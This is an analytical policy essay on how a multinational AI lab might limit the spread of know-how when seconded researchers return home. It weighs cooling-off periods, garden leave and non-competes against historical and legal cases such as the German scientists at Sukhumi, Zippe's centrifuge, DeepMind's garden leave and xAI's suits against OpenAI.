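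Governments have tried paying scientists to stay before, when the Soviet Union collapsed and thousands of weapons scientists were suddenly poor. In 1992 the United States, the European Community, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center, which paid them to do civilian research. In *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005), Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber reported a survey of 602 Russian scientists with skills relevant to weapons. About a fifth said they would consider working in Iran, Iraq, North Korea or Syria, and those who had received Western grants were significantly less willing.

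The survey recorded only what people said they would consider, and few would admit to a surveyor that they planned to build bombs for North Korea. The grants also did not go to scientists at random. The winners may have had better prospects or more sympathy for the West, which would have made them less tempted even without a grant.

Ina Ganguli's *Saving Soviet Science* (2017) gives firmer evidence on whether money keeps people in research, though from a different programme. The financier George Soros funded $500 grants for more than 28,000 Soviet scientists who had published enough to qualify. Ganguli compared scientists who just met the publication threshold with those who just missed it. Those who got the money published more and were more likely to stay in science.

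A few hundred dollars could matter so much because the scientists' salaries had nearly vanished. By contrast, several employers bid against each other for a frontier AI researcher, so a modest grant would not change her plans. The lab might do better to spend most of its retention money on the people whose departure would hurt it most at the time. If a team had just finished a major training run, the lab could offer its members a large bonus for staying another eighteen months, by which time much of what they learned from the run would be out of date.

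## Would a cooling-off period make the know-how stale?

If a secondee had to wait six months or a year before doing related work at home, many of the methods she had learned would be out of date by the time she could use them. But this would only happen if her home programme kept improving while she waited. Her judgement would also stay useful for much longer than her methods.

A bonus can delay a secondee's departure, but she has to go home eventually. The lab could let her go on condition that she does no frontier AI work for a set time, known as a cooling-off period. It is called garden leave if the old employer keeps paying her salary. The lab's rule would be much stricter than the European Commission's, which lets former experts start work back home the next day.

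### How much would a wait remove?

Suppose a secondee leaves in January 2028 for an institute that is twelve months behind the lab, and both keep improving at the same pace. If she starts work at once, she knows a year's worth of methods that are new to her colleagues. If she has to wait until July, they will already have discovered half of those methods or read about them. She has learned nothing from the lab since January, so she can teach them only the other six months' worth. By January 2029, they will know everything she knew when she left.

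In general, if the lab's lead is L months and she waits c months, she brings L − c months of progress. If better methods make training g times more efficient each year, her progress reduces the computing her colleagues need by a factor of g^((L − c)/12). This formula is a rough sketch and doesn't come from any published study. It also assumes that she knows everything the lab knew on the day she left, so it gives an upper limit. If efficiency triples each year (g = 3), the results are:

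| Lab's lead when she leaves | No wait | 6-month wait | 12-month wait | 24-month wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 months | 1.4× | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| 12 months | 3× | 1.7× | Nothing | Nothing |
| 24 months | 9× | 5.2× | 3× | Nothing |
| 12 months, but the home programme stands still | 3× | 3× | 3× | 3× |

A factor of 3 cuts the institute's cost for a $90 million training run to $30 million. After a six-month wait, the same run would cost about $52 million.

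A cooling-off period has to last as long as the lab's lead to remove the whole benefit of the know-how. If the institute is four months behind, a four-month wait is enough, but her methods would have saved it less than a third of its computing. If it is two years behind, her methods could cut its computing to a ninth, but she would have to wait two years, which few researchers or governments would accept. A cooling-off period therefore works best when the lead is short and the know-how would save the least computing. A shorter wait still helps with a two-year lead, since waiting one year reduces the saving from 9× to 3×.

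The last row of the table matters if the lab comes with a treaty. Forethought's draft would stop members from training very large models without the project's approval. A home programme that cannot train such models has fewer chances to discover better methods itself, so it catches up more slowly. If it didn't catch up at all, a secondee's know-how would be no staler after a five-year wait.

A treaty would probably slow home programmes without stopping them, because their staff could still read papers and run small experiments. If a programme improved at half the lab's pace, a twelve-month wait would cut a leaver's lead over it by only six months. Home programmes could also slow without a treaty, since member states would be sending the lab money and some of their best researchers. A multinational lab is therefore less able than a company to count on others to keep working hard while a leaver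 waits, because its members pooled their efforts partly to avoid each doing the work themselves.

### How fast do methods go out of date?

The factor of three a year comes from the same research as the eight-month halving time that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) estimated how quickly better methods reduced the computing power a language model needs. They compared many statistical models of the data. The ten that predicted best gave a median halving time of 7.8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

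That interval is extremely wide, implying that methods improve by a factor of between 1.6 and 256 a year. The top of the range is hard to believe, but 1.6 is plausible. At that rate, a secondee who went straight back to a programme twelve months behind would save it at most 38% of its computing, so a cooling-off period would make little difference.

Progress may also be much less steady than the formula assumes. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the efficiency gains it measured, at 2023 levels of computing, to one change, the switch from an older design called the LSTM to the transformer. (The percentage counts every doubling in efficiency equally.) Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and the amount of data.

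If a few discoveries account for most of the progress, a leaver's know-how doesn't go stale gradually. Suppose the lab makes a breakthrough in December, the secondee leaves in January, and her institute would need until the following December to find the same thing. After a six-month wait, the formula gives her about half of her original lead. In fact, all of the breakthrough would still be new to her institute, and would stay new until her colleagues found it themselves. But if she had left in November, she wouldn't have known about it. The lab would do better to base each leaver's wait on what they have seen, with a longer wait after a breakthrough, than to give everyone the same number of months.

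The shelf life of know-how also varies widely, from weeks to years, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. Their example of a long-lasting insight is training models on human preferences. Anyone who had learned the method before its inventors published it could have used it to improve every later model they built. Waiting a year would have made no difference unless somebody else had published or found the method in that time.

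The benefit also seems to depend on how much computing power the home programme has. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* finds that methods improved far less for small models than for large ones. For training runs of 10¹⁶ operations, ten years of progress may have improved efficiency by a factor of only 20, or about 1.35 a year. One modern AI chip could do such a run in about ten seconds, so the figure doesn't apply directly to a national institute. But it suggests that a programme with modest computers would gain less from a returning secondee than the table implies, whether or not she waited.

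A returning secondee's methods would also close only part of the gap. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the computing used to train frontier models has been growing about fivefold a year, on top of the threefold gain from better methods. A programme a year behind on both is therefore at about a fifteenfold disadvantage. A secondee who went back immediately and told her colleagues everything could reduce that to fivefold, but they would have to buy chips to close the rest.

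### How far behind would a home programme be?

The lead is just as hard to estimate. One possible guide is the gap between the best closed models, which their developers keep to themselves, and the best open-weight models, which anyone can download. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, finds that open models have trailed by four months on average since January 2026. Its earlier estimate was three months.

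The gap is wider in some fields. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six or seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026, and about seven for a test of visual and spatial reasoning. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones and concludes that the gap is almost twice what the public tests show. If so, the four-month gap could be nearly eight months. The post adds that private tests may sometimes exaggerate the gap, because testers often use open models through outside companies that may run them badly.

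If the lab's lead is four to eight months, a secondee's methods would be worth a factor of 1.4 to 2.1 on her first day home and nothing after an eight-month wait. These figures assume that the gap in know-how is the same as the gap between models, which it probably isn't. A government institute can download a model that is four months behind the frontier without being able to train one that is two years behind. Some developers also train their models partly on the answers of better ones, so they can catch up in ability without learning how the better models were made. The open-model gap is a fair guide to the lab's lead over a strong company like DeepSeek. But the lab's lead over a public institute that has never attempted a frontier training run could easily be two or three years, and much of the know-how would then still be useful after a one-year wait.

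### What would she still know after a year?

The formula covers methods, which the field replaces quickly. A secondee who comes back after a year may find that nobody uses her team's settings any more. But her judgement will still be useful, because new methods tend to go wrong in some of the same ways as old ones. Research taste probably lasts even longer, since it depends less on any particular method.

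A researcher's judgement fades without practice. If it lost half its value every five years, which is only a guess, 87% of it would be left after a year's wait. Her methods, though, could be worthless to a programme that was twelve months behind when she left, because it could have caught up by then. The wait would have removed the part of her know-how that was going out of date anyway.

A cooling-off period would still delay the use of her judgement, and in a close race a year's delay is worth having. If her institute is about to start an important training run, it would have to do that run without her, though she would be just as useful for the next one.

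The cooling-off period also has to keep a departing employee from sharing know-how informally. A six-month ban on working on AI will not stop her from having lunch with her old colleagues, and she could use that time to pass on a short insight or warn them about a bad idea. If she did, the lab would have delayed only the help that requires her to do hands-on work.

### Two and a half years on the Black Sea

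The Soviet Union once made a large group of foreign scientists wait before sending them home. In 1945 and 1946 it took many German nuclear scientists and technicians, not all of them willing, to work on its atomic programme. According to *Contributions of German Scientists to the Soviet Atomic Energy Program*, a CIA assessment from the 1950s that is now public, the authorities took all the Germans at Sukhumi, on the Black Sea, off classified work in the autumn of 1952 and let them publish papers for the first time since their arrival. The first group went home in March 1955, after a "cooling off" period of about two and a half years.

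The Soviets took another precaution besides the wait. The CIA found that they had set up parallel research groups on the same problems, some mixed and some entirely Soviet. Results from the German groups went to the Soviet ones, but very little came back. When the Germans left, they therefore knew a lot about their own work but not much about what the Soviets had done with it.

The German scientists talked when they got home. American intelligence officers questioned them, according to Oleynikov's *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project* (2000), and the British were just as interested. About 3,000 deported German scientists, from all fields, came back between 1949 and 1958, according to *Britain's exploitation of Occupied Germany for scientific and technical intelligence*, a Cambridge thesis. The CIA's assessment describes which sites worked on which problems and roughly how much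 the Germans had helped. It estimates that one group had probably speeded up the production of uranium metal by six to twelve months. That sort of information was still of some use after two and a half years, because sites and organisations change more slowly than methods.

Much of the Germans' technical knowledge was probably never worth protecting from the Americans. Several German groups had worked on gaseous diffusion, which enriches uranium by forcing it through porous barriers. The United States had built a huge diffusion plant during the war, and Oleynikov reports that Soviet spies had obtained its blueprints. The Germans had designed better barriers for the Soviet plants, but the Soviet Union was still catching up with the United States in this field. In the formula, the Soviet lead was zero or less, so there was no lead for a cooling-off period to remove.

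### Zippe had it in his head

The same precaution failed completely with Gernot Zippe, an Austrian physicist whom the Soviets had taken prisoner. Zippe ran the experiments in the German physicist Max Steenbeck's group of more than 60 people, which was trying to enrich uranium with centrifuges. He worked on the centrifuges until about 1954. Oleynikov reports that he then spent two years in a transition camp in Kiev before returning to the West in 1956.

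The next year he went to a conference on centrifuges and found that Western researchers were far behind his old group. He had no notes or reports because the Soviets had not let him take any. "I had it in my head," he told the *New York Times* many years later, in an article that Electricity Forum reprinted as *Slender and Elegant, It Fuels the Bomb*. In 1958 and 1959 he rebuilt the Soviet machine at the University of Virginia.

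The two years in Kiev made little difference because the Americans had not been catching up. They had given up on centrifuges in 1944, since they could not get one to run reliably. Wellerstein (2012), in *Zippe's Centrifuges*, summarises research by the physicist R. Scott Kemp on what the Soviet group had changed. The rotor stood on the tip of a needle, so there was almost no friction. Loose bearings let it find its own balance without vibrating, and magnetic fields drove it round, as in an electric motor. Engineers had known how to do nearly all of this since about 1900, and the Americans could have built such a machine during the war. The centrifuge shows that progress can depend on a few ideas, each short enough to remember, which stay valuable until somebody else thinks of them.

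The case is an imperfect test, because the Soviet authorities may not have been trying very hard to keep the centrifuge secret. Wellerstein writes that Zippe and his colleagues persuaded the authorities to release them early in return for help selling centrifuges in Europe. Oleynikov reports that Zippe applied for a patent with the consent of a senior Soviet official. A Soviet engineer who had also worked on the machine later accused Zippe of taking credit for other people's ideas. He explained that his government hadn't protested because it wanted to hide how good its centrifuges were. A multinational lab could face the same problem, since complaining about a leaked method would reveal to everyone that it works.

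The Soviet Union made the diffusion specialists and Zippe wait for roughly the same time, although the specialists probably didn't need to wait at all and even ten years might have been too short for Zippe. To set better waiting periods, the Soviets would have needed to know how far the West had got with each method. A multinational lab would find this kind of information easier to get because its members are allies, but a home programme still has little reason to announce that it gave up on an idea two years ago.

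Zippe had already described his work in public reports by the time the United States tried to restrict centrifuge technology in 1960. Kemp counts at least twenty countries that have since built or acquired centrifuges. Zippe was far from the only cause, but once his reports were public, the length of any cooling-off period for him no longer mattered.

The rocket scientist Qian Xuesen waited five years, twice as long as the Germans. He had helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, but in 1950 the United States withdrew his security clearance and then kept him in the country until 1955. He then went to China, where he became a leader of its new missile programme. The details he remembered of American rockets were by then at least five years old, but China had almost no missile industry, so even old details would have been new there. It also needed someone who knew how to organise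 such a project and train its engineers. China's leaders seem to have thought he was still useful, though we can't tell how much he sped up the programme, because the Soviet Union also sent missiles and advisers.

### A year of garden leave at Google DeepMind

AI companies have started to use cooling-off periods too. In April 2025 Business Insider, as quoted by Slashdot, reported that some of Google DeepMind's staff in Britain had agreed not to work for a competitor for up to twelve months after leaving. The report relied on four anonymous former employees. DeepMind kept paying those it put on garden leave. According to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules*, the full year applied to some senior researchers. Quantitative trading firms have long used cooling-off periods for a similar reason, since a trading strategy loses much of its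 value once competitors copy it or the market changes.

On the figures above, twelve months is long enough to make a researcher's methods useless to a rival that is up to a year behind. But many people who leave DeepMind go to companies that are hardly behind. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures from Zeki Data, a British firm that used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. Of those who had left DeepMind in the previous twelve months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. When a researcher leaves for Anthropic or OpenAI, the main benefit of garden leave may be that it keeps a good researcher from working for a rival for a year.

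Garden leave evidently hasn't kept people at DeepMind. The company hired about twelve researchers and engineers for every one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. It would be wrong to blame garden leave for the decline, because Nolan doesn't mention it and the staff she interviewed talked about low morale, better pay elsewhere and the chance to own shares in companies about to go public. Zeki's figures also cover DeepMind's staff worldwide, while the reports of garden leave concern Britain.

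DeepMind also delays some sensitive papers on generative AI by six months, according to a 2025 *Financial Times* report cited by Nolan. This delay may be a better guide to how long its methods stay valuable. If DeepMind is willing to publish a method after six months, it can't think the method needs protecting for much longer. But the company presumably never publishes its best methods, which are the ones a rival would most want to learn from a leaver.

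### What would it cost?

A lab could afford to pay salaries during the cooling-off period. If L people leave each year and each waits c months, L × c/12 people are waiting at any time. The lab described earlier, with 700 employees and 300 secondees, would lose 220 people a year, so with a twelve-month wait it would always have 220 on garden leave. If they earned $400,000 each, which is a guess, this would cost $88 million a year, or about 8% of the $1.1 billion that Abecassis and colleagues expect one leading training run to cost in 2026. A six-month wait would cost half as much.

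The loss of their work would be harder to accept. For every nine people working at the lab, two more would be at home doing nothing related to AI. The loss would be worst for small countries, since lending someone to the lab for two years would mean doing without her for three.

A government that lends someone to the lab could also get her back less useful than when she left. If the lab is only four months ahead and her cooling-off period lasts twelve, her colleagues at home will be eight months ahead of her when she returns. She would be out of practice and would have to learn their new methods before she could help. A government that expected this might keep its best people at home and lend the lab someone it could spare.

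Employees who plan to move on would worry instead that new employers won't wait for them. TechRepublic quotes a former DeepMind employee who asked, "Who wants to sign you for starting in a year?" and said that a year was "forever in AI". A secondee wouldn't have this problem because she has a job to go back to. But with a one-year cooling-off period, one of the lab's own employees on a three-year contract would give up four years of her career for three years of experience. To recruit her, the lab would probably have to offer more money or a shorter wait than companies in places where cooling-off periods are rare.

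People will also accept a wait more easily if they know when it will end. The Germans in the Soviet Union often didn't know. Oleynikov describes two scientists at a reactor laboratory who had signed two-year contracts in 1946 and went on strike in 1948, when the authorities fenced the site. It is unclear whether they were protesting about the fence or still not being allowed home. The authorities imprisoned both, and one got 25 years in labour camps. In about 1950 Steenbeck asked the head of the atomic programme, Lavrenty Beria, to give his group contracts with an end date, and Zippe signed his that November. Before anyone starts work, an AI lab should give them a contract that states how long the wait will be, with clear rules for when a breakthrough could make it longer.

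### Waiting before she leaves

Garden leave suits a company whose staff leave for a rival, because the company pays their salaries during the wait and has good reason to check that they aren't working. A secondee's government, however, would be paying her to stay away from its own researchers, and would have little reason to check whether she was attending their planning meetings. The lab could pay her salary during the wait instead, but it would still struggle to check what she was doing in another country, and a court there might not enforce the agreement.

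The lab could avoid some of this by making secondees wait before they go home, as the Soviet Union did at Sukhumi, but without keeping them under guard. For the last six months of a two-year loan, a secondee would lose her access to training methods and move to other work, such as testing or adapting finished models, or writing up results that the lab had decided to publish. Her knowledge of the methods would then be six months old when she left. With 150 secondees leaving each year, the lab would gain 75 person-years of work annually from people who would otherwise be idle, though it would not be the work they had come to do.

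A researcher who spent her cooling-off period at the lab would have to move to another building, or at least another floor, to avoid hearing about her old team's progress. Her judgement would not fade much, since she would still be working with models every day. If the lab copied the European Commission's rules on ending a loan, her government could also avoid the cooling-off period by recalling her on the day she was due to lose her access. The founding agreement would need to require her to serve any remaining months at home, though the lab could do little to check that she did.

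The lab could use its own schedule for sharing results as a starting point for the length of the wait. Suppose it gives all its members a full account of its new methods every six months, as Abecassis and colleagues' idea of regular sharing might allow. Nothing a secondee remembered from before the latest account would then be secret from her home programme. A wait longer than six months would only deprive her government of the judgement she had gained at the lab, which was part of its reason for lending her.

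## Could a non-compete bind a researcher who goes home?

A non-compete could stop one of the lab's own employees from joining a rival company for about a year, if the lab was in a country that enforces such agreements. It would do very little to restrain a secondee, because the lab would usually have to ask a court in her own country to stop her from working for her own government.

Any cooling-off period requires a contract, usually a non-compete, which bars a former employee from working for rivals for a stated time. A lab could also rely on a confidentiality agreement, which forbids staff to disclose or use the information it describes. Trade-secret law forbids much the same thing even without a signed agreement, but it covers only information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect.

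| | What does it forbid? | What must the lab prove? | What happens to skill? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confidentiality agreement | Disclosing or using information that the contract covers | That she disclosed or used it | She can use it at once |
| Trade-secret law | Improperly acquiring, disclosing or using a secret | That the information was secret and somebody misused it | She can use it at once |
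| Non-compete | Working for a rival for a stated time | That she took the job and the ban is reasonable | It stays idle until the ban ends |

A non-compete is the easiest restriction to monitor. The lab can check a conference programme to see where a former researcher works, but it can't hear what she tells her new colleagues.

### Why the law lets people keep their skills

Courts generally let people use the skill and experience they gained in a job, since otherwise anyone who became good at their work could never change employer. In a 1986 English case, *Faccenda Chicken v Fowler*, a sales manager left a firm that sold chickens from vans, started a rival business and hired several of his old colleagues. The Court of Appeal let them use what they knew about the firm's customers, routes and prices, because it wasn't a trade secret and their contracts had no clause against it. The European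 Union's 2016 directive on trade secrets also leaves employees free to use skills they honestly acquired at work.

A California appeal court took the same view of software engineers in 2020, after a start-up called Hooked Media sued Apple for hiring some of its staff. The engineers had probably drawn on what they learned at Hooked when they built Apple's recommendation system, but the court found that this did not matter, according to the law firm Proskauer. Mondaq's *File First, Pay Later* quotes the court's reasoning that forbidding someone to use her own knowledge would be "equivalent to retroactively imposing on the employee a covenant not to compete".

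The exact settings the secondee learned during her eighteen months in the lab's reinforcement learning team could well be trade secrets. Her habit of reading a model's answers before trusting a high score is a skill. Her hunch that an idea won't work could be either, depending on whether she is remembering one of the lab's experiments or drawing on general experience.

A non-compete avoids that argument by temporarily keeping everything she knows out of use, including skills she could use without harming the lab. A colleague who only tested finished models would have to wait as long as she did, unless the lab wrote different terms for him.

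### Which country's law would apply?

Much depends on where the lab is. California's *Business and Professions Code section 16600* makes non-competes in employment contracts void "no matter how narrowly tailored", with a few exceptions, such as for people who sell a business. Anthropic and OpenAI both have their headquarters in San Francisco. If Forethought's proposed project hired one of them to build its models, it couldn't use non-competes for most of the key staff.

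California also tries to protect people who signed a non-compete elsewhere. *Business and Professions Code section 16600.5* makes a void clause unenforceable regardless of where and when it was signed, and an employer who tries to enforce one commits a civil violation. In *CA SB699*, the bill that added this section, the California Legislature declared that the state's policy overrides other states' laws when an employee looks for work in California.

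Suppose a lab in Munich has a valid German non-compete with a researcher who then joins a company in San Francisco. A Californian court would probably refuse to enforce it. A German court could still order her to stop working for the company, but the order would matter to her mainly if she had property in Germany or wanted to work there again.

In April 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued a rule that would have banned nearly all non-competes nationwide, as California does. The FTC estimates that non-competes cover some 30 million people, or one American worker in five. A federal court set the rule aside before it took effect. In September 2025 the FTC, by then under Republican control, voted 3–1 to drop its appeal, according to Michigan Public's *Under Trump, the Federal Trade Commission is abandoning its ban on noncompetes* (2025). *Trump FTC Abandons Non-Compete Clause Rule,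 Prioritizes Enforcement Actions*, by Gibson Dunn, the law firm that got the rule overturned, reports that the FTC now intends to challenge particular non-competes in court. The states therefore still mostly decide whether to allow non-competes, and they disagree. Florida, for example, passed a law in 2025 that allows non-competes of up to four years for well-paid employees.

British courts enforce a non-compete if it protects a legitimate interest of the employer and goes no further than necessary. In practice, they seldom enforce one for more than a year. In its *Working paper on options for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts* (2025), the UK government asked for views until February 2026 on changes ranging from a time limit to an outright ban. A ban wouldn't necessarily end garden leave, because in Britain an employee on garden leave is usually still serving her notice.

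In France, Germany and Italy, an employer has to pay a former employee for as long as a non-compete lasts. Mishcon de Reya, a British law firm, notes that this "continental model" is not among the British government's main options. German law requires at least half of the employee's last pay and limits the ban to two years. French courts treat a non-compete with no payment as void. France and Germany are both founders of EFAI, so if the European lab settled in either country and wanted non-competes, it would have to budget for these payments. Keeping 220 people waiting at any time would cost $44 million a year at half pay, instead of $88 million at full pay, though researchers used to frontier salaries might consider half pay too low.

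### Could a court keep her from a job because of what she knows?

Even without a non-compete, some American courts will bar a former employee from a new job if she could hardly do it without using her old employer's secrets, a doctrine called inevitable disclosure. The best-known case began in 1994, when William Redmond, a PepsiCo manager, accepted a job at Quaker, which made the rival drink Gatorade. He knew PepsiCo's prices and plans for the coming year, and had signed a confidentiality agreement but no non-compete. A federal court kept him from starting until the following May.

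Our secondee seems to fit this doctrine even better than Redmond did, because within weeks of leaving the lab she is planning the same kind of training run for another developer. But it counted against Redmond that he hadn't been frank with PepsiCo about his new job, whereas the secondee has hidden nothing. The lab took her on knowing when she would leave and whom she would work for, so it would struggle to persuade a judge that her return was a threat.

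American law also limits the doctrine. Californian courts reject it entirely because they think it would turn ordinary employment agreements into non-competes, according to Mondaq's *XAI V. OpenAI*. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a judge can put conditions on an employee's new job but can't forbid her to take it. Even conditions require evidence that the employee threatens to misuse a secret, not just that she knows it.

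### What AI companies have won in court

AI companies have done best in court against people who took files. In the summer of 2025, eight engineers and executives left Elon Musk's xAI, nearly all for OpenAI. xAI accused one of the engineers, Xuechen Li, of uploading its source code to a personal cloud account.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) barred Li from any generative AI role at OpenAI or another competitor until xAI had confirmed the deletion of all its confidential information in his possession. It also barred him from discussing generative AI with a competitor's staff. OpenAI then withdrew its job offer.

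For Li, the order worked much like a non-compete, in a state where a non-compete would have been void. But the ban lasted only until xAI's files were gone. Li had to hand over his devices and passwords so that specialists could find and remove the company's material, and then he could start work. A similar order would probably not stop a secondee who took no files, because a court could not have her memory erased.

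xAI did much worse when it sued OpenAI itself. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026 because xAI hadn't alleged that OpenAI encouraged the thefts or used anything its recruits had taken, according to Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi's claims of trade secret theft* (2026). xAI tried again with a narrower claim. It alleged that Li had revealed its reinforcement learning methods in a presentation he gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. Lin dismissed that claim too, in June, and didn't let xAI amend it again.

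Lin's reasoning would suit a home programme very well. According to Mondaq, she held that a company unlawfully acquires a secret only if it does something active to get it, and that OpenAI had only received any secrets Li might have disclosed. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports that she also distinguished asking a new recruit about past work from encouraging theft. If other courts agreed, a secondee's institute could ask her about her two years at the lab with little legal risk.

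The institute could still be liable if it knowingly used one of the lab's secrets, but the lab would have trouble proving it. A company whose customer list is taken notices when a competitor starts calling its customers, but Mondaq points out that nobody can easily tell from outside whether a language model depends on a particular piece of code or method. The lab would need access to the institute's records, and Lin refused to let xAI sue first and look for the evidence afterwards. In July OpenAI asked the court to make xAI pay more than $1 million of OpenAI's legal fees.

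Prosecutors can search for evidence that a company can't get, but their results have also been mixed. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, copied more than 500 confidential files about the company's systems for training large models to a personal account. Meanwhile, he founded an AI company in China. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a document he circulated in 2023: "We have experience with Google's ten-thousand-card computational power platform". According to the document, they only needed to copy and upgrade it.

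A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions. Espionage, unlike theft, required prosecutors to show that Ding knew or intended that he would benefit a foreign state. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* reports that they could link him only to Chinese companies. For the thefts, he was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison and has to pay Google more than $189,000, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that he is appealing.

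Ding had a right to mention his experience with Google's platform, but he committed a crime by taking the files. If he had left with only what he remembered, prosecutors would have had a much weaker case, and Google might never have reported him.

Apple's suit against OpenAI, filed in July 2026, also focuses on files and objects. Apple alleges that one former engineer used a software bug to download its documents after he left, and that an OpenAI executive told job candidates to bring "actual parts" to interviews. Apple hasn't yet proved any of this. Employers are much more likely to notice a large download than a helpful remark, so such cases don't show that people rarely pass on what they remember.

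In *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector*, the lawyers Counihan, Damm and Solowiejczyk advise AI companies to make recruits certify that they don't possess a former employer's confidential information. Our secondee could honestly certify that she had brought no files, but she would have to refuse to sign if the form also covered what she remembered.

### How chipmakers fared when their engineers left

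Chipmaking has a longer record of such disputes. Liang Mong-song worked for about seventeen years at TSMC, Taiwan's leading chipmaker, and left in 2009 with a two-year non-compete. He spent part of those two years teaching at a South Korean university with close ties to Samsung, then joined Samsung in July 2011, a few months after the non-compete expired. TSMC sued him, and in 2014 a Taiwanese appeal court barred him from working for Samsung until the end of 2015. Taiwan's supreme court upheld the order in August 2015.

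This was a tough order, since the non-compete had expired years earlier. But by the time of the final ruling, Liang had been at Samsung for four years and had four months left to wait. Earlier that year, Samsung had beaten TSMC to mass production of an important new generation of chips. Samsung had thousands of other engineers, so outsiders can't tell how much Liang contributed to this.

In 2017 Liang became joint chief executive of SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. When he offered to resign three years later, he wrote that he and about 2,000 engineers had taken its technology from 28 nanometres to 7 in under three years, a job that would normally take ten or more. He was angry and may have exaggerated, but analysts did find 7-nanometre chips from SMIC on the market in 2022. His knowledge of TSMC's methods was eight years old when he arrived, although he had worked at Samsung since.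 He probably helped SMIC mostly through his judgement and his ability to run a difficult project, and no reasonable non-compete would have lasted long enough to stop that.

South Korean courts have also been slow to enforce non-competes. A memory-chip designer with a two-year non-compete left SK hynix in July 2022 and joined Micron, its American competitor. SK hynix applied for an injunction in August 2023. In early 2024, with about five months of the non-compete left, a court in Seoul ordered him to stop working for Micron or pay 10 million won (about $7,500) a day. If an AI lab took as long to get an order, a one-year non-compete would expire before the court ruled.

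Both engineers faced a court in the country that was losing their know-how. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, had less success when its know-how went to China. In 2019 it won a judgment of $845 million in California against XTAL, a company founded by former employees, but XTAL went bankrupt and a related company in Beijing stayed in business.

Reuters reported in December 2025, in *How China built its "Manhattan Project" to rival the West in AI chips*, that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype of ASML's most advanced type of machine with the help of former ASML engineers, some of whom worked under false names. The report relied on anonymous sources, and the prototype had not yet produced a working chip. If the report is right, the engineers' promises to ASML did not stop them from helping.

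### When the rival is her own employer

The members of a multinational lab would be on much better terms than ASML and the Chinese government, and their courts would be more willing to help each other. Even so, a judge in a secondee's own country would decide whether that country could use her skills.

A secondee remains employed by her home institute throughout the loan, so she doesn't take a new job when it ends. If the institute then assigned her to its next training run, a non-compete with the lab would forbid her to follow her own employer's instructions. She would have to risk either losing her job or being sued by the lab. A sensible researcher wouldn't sign such a clause unless her institute promised in writing not to assign her work that the clause forbids.

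In the European Union, an employer can generally sue an employee only in the country where she lives, even if she signed a contract before the dispute that names different courts. If these rules cover secondees, as they probably would where the lab directs their work, a lab in France would have to sue a Polish secondee in Poland once she had gone home. Outside the EU, the lab might get an order from a court in its host country, but that court couldn't do much to enforce it against someone who stayed in Seoul.

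A judge in Seoul would find it harder to stop a Korean researcher, on a Korean public salary, from working on Korea's AI programme than to protect a Korean company by stopping an engineer from joining Micron. The judge could refuse without being biased, because courts often consider the public interest and whether the employee got anything in return for the ban, and the lab may have paid her nothing. Her government could also argue that it part-owns the lab and lent her to it partly so that she would learn.

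The lab might never take a returning researcher to court to enforce a non-compete. Its managers would answer to a board on which her government had a seat. The other governments would have their own secondees coming home soon, so few of them would want to set a precedent for enforcement.

If the lab is an international organisation, it will usually have immunity, so national courts can't hear cases against it unless it agrees. It can still sue a former researcher, but by going to court it may lose its protection against related claims from the researcher. A judge may also be reluctant to enforce a contract for an employer that the researcher couldn't have sued in the same court.

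International organisations settle disputes with their staff in special tribunals rather than ordinary courts. CERN and the OPCW, for example, use the tribunal of the International Labour Organization in Geneva. It exists to hear complaints by staff against their organisation, so a lab couldn't use it to sue a researcher who had gone home, and the tribunal couldn't give orders to the institute that employs her. EFAI would avoid this particular problem if it became a company, as planned, because it would then use ordinary courts like any other employer.

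A lab with immunity could get around some of this by holding back money. It could promise each employee a bonus of one year's salary, payable a year after she leaves if she hasn't worked for a rival. The lab would then not need an order from a foreign court. If it refused to pay, the employee would have to bring the case, and the tribunal could hear it.

This should work fairly well for the lab's own employees if the bonus is large enough to compete with a rival's offer. It would work less well for secondees, because a government that badly wanted its researcher back at work could pay her the bonus itself, although the lab would then not have to pay it.

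### How many people would it hold, and how many would it put off?

Michigan provided the best-known test of whether non-competes keep people in their jobs. The state had banned them for decades, but its lawmakers seem to have repealed the ban by accident when they reformed competition law in 1985. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2009) used patent records to compare inventors' moves between employers in Michigan with those in other states that continued not to enforce non-competes. Hardly anyone had asked for the change, so it is unlikely that companies lobbied for it because their inventors were already leaving.

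After the repeal, Michigan's inventors changed jobs about 8% less often than expected based on the other states. The effect was roughly twice as large for narrow specialists and for people whose skills were closely tied to their employer. Frontier AI researchers are probably more like these groups. With a 16% reduction, a lab that would otherwise lose 100 researchers a year would still lose 84.

The effect on people with an enforceable non-compete must have been larger, because the study also counted inventors who had never signed one. But companies today compete much harder for AI researchers than anyone did for car engineers in the 1980s, and a rival that wants a researcher enough can pay her to wait out the non-compete.

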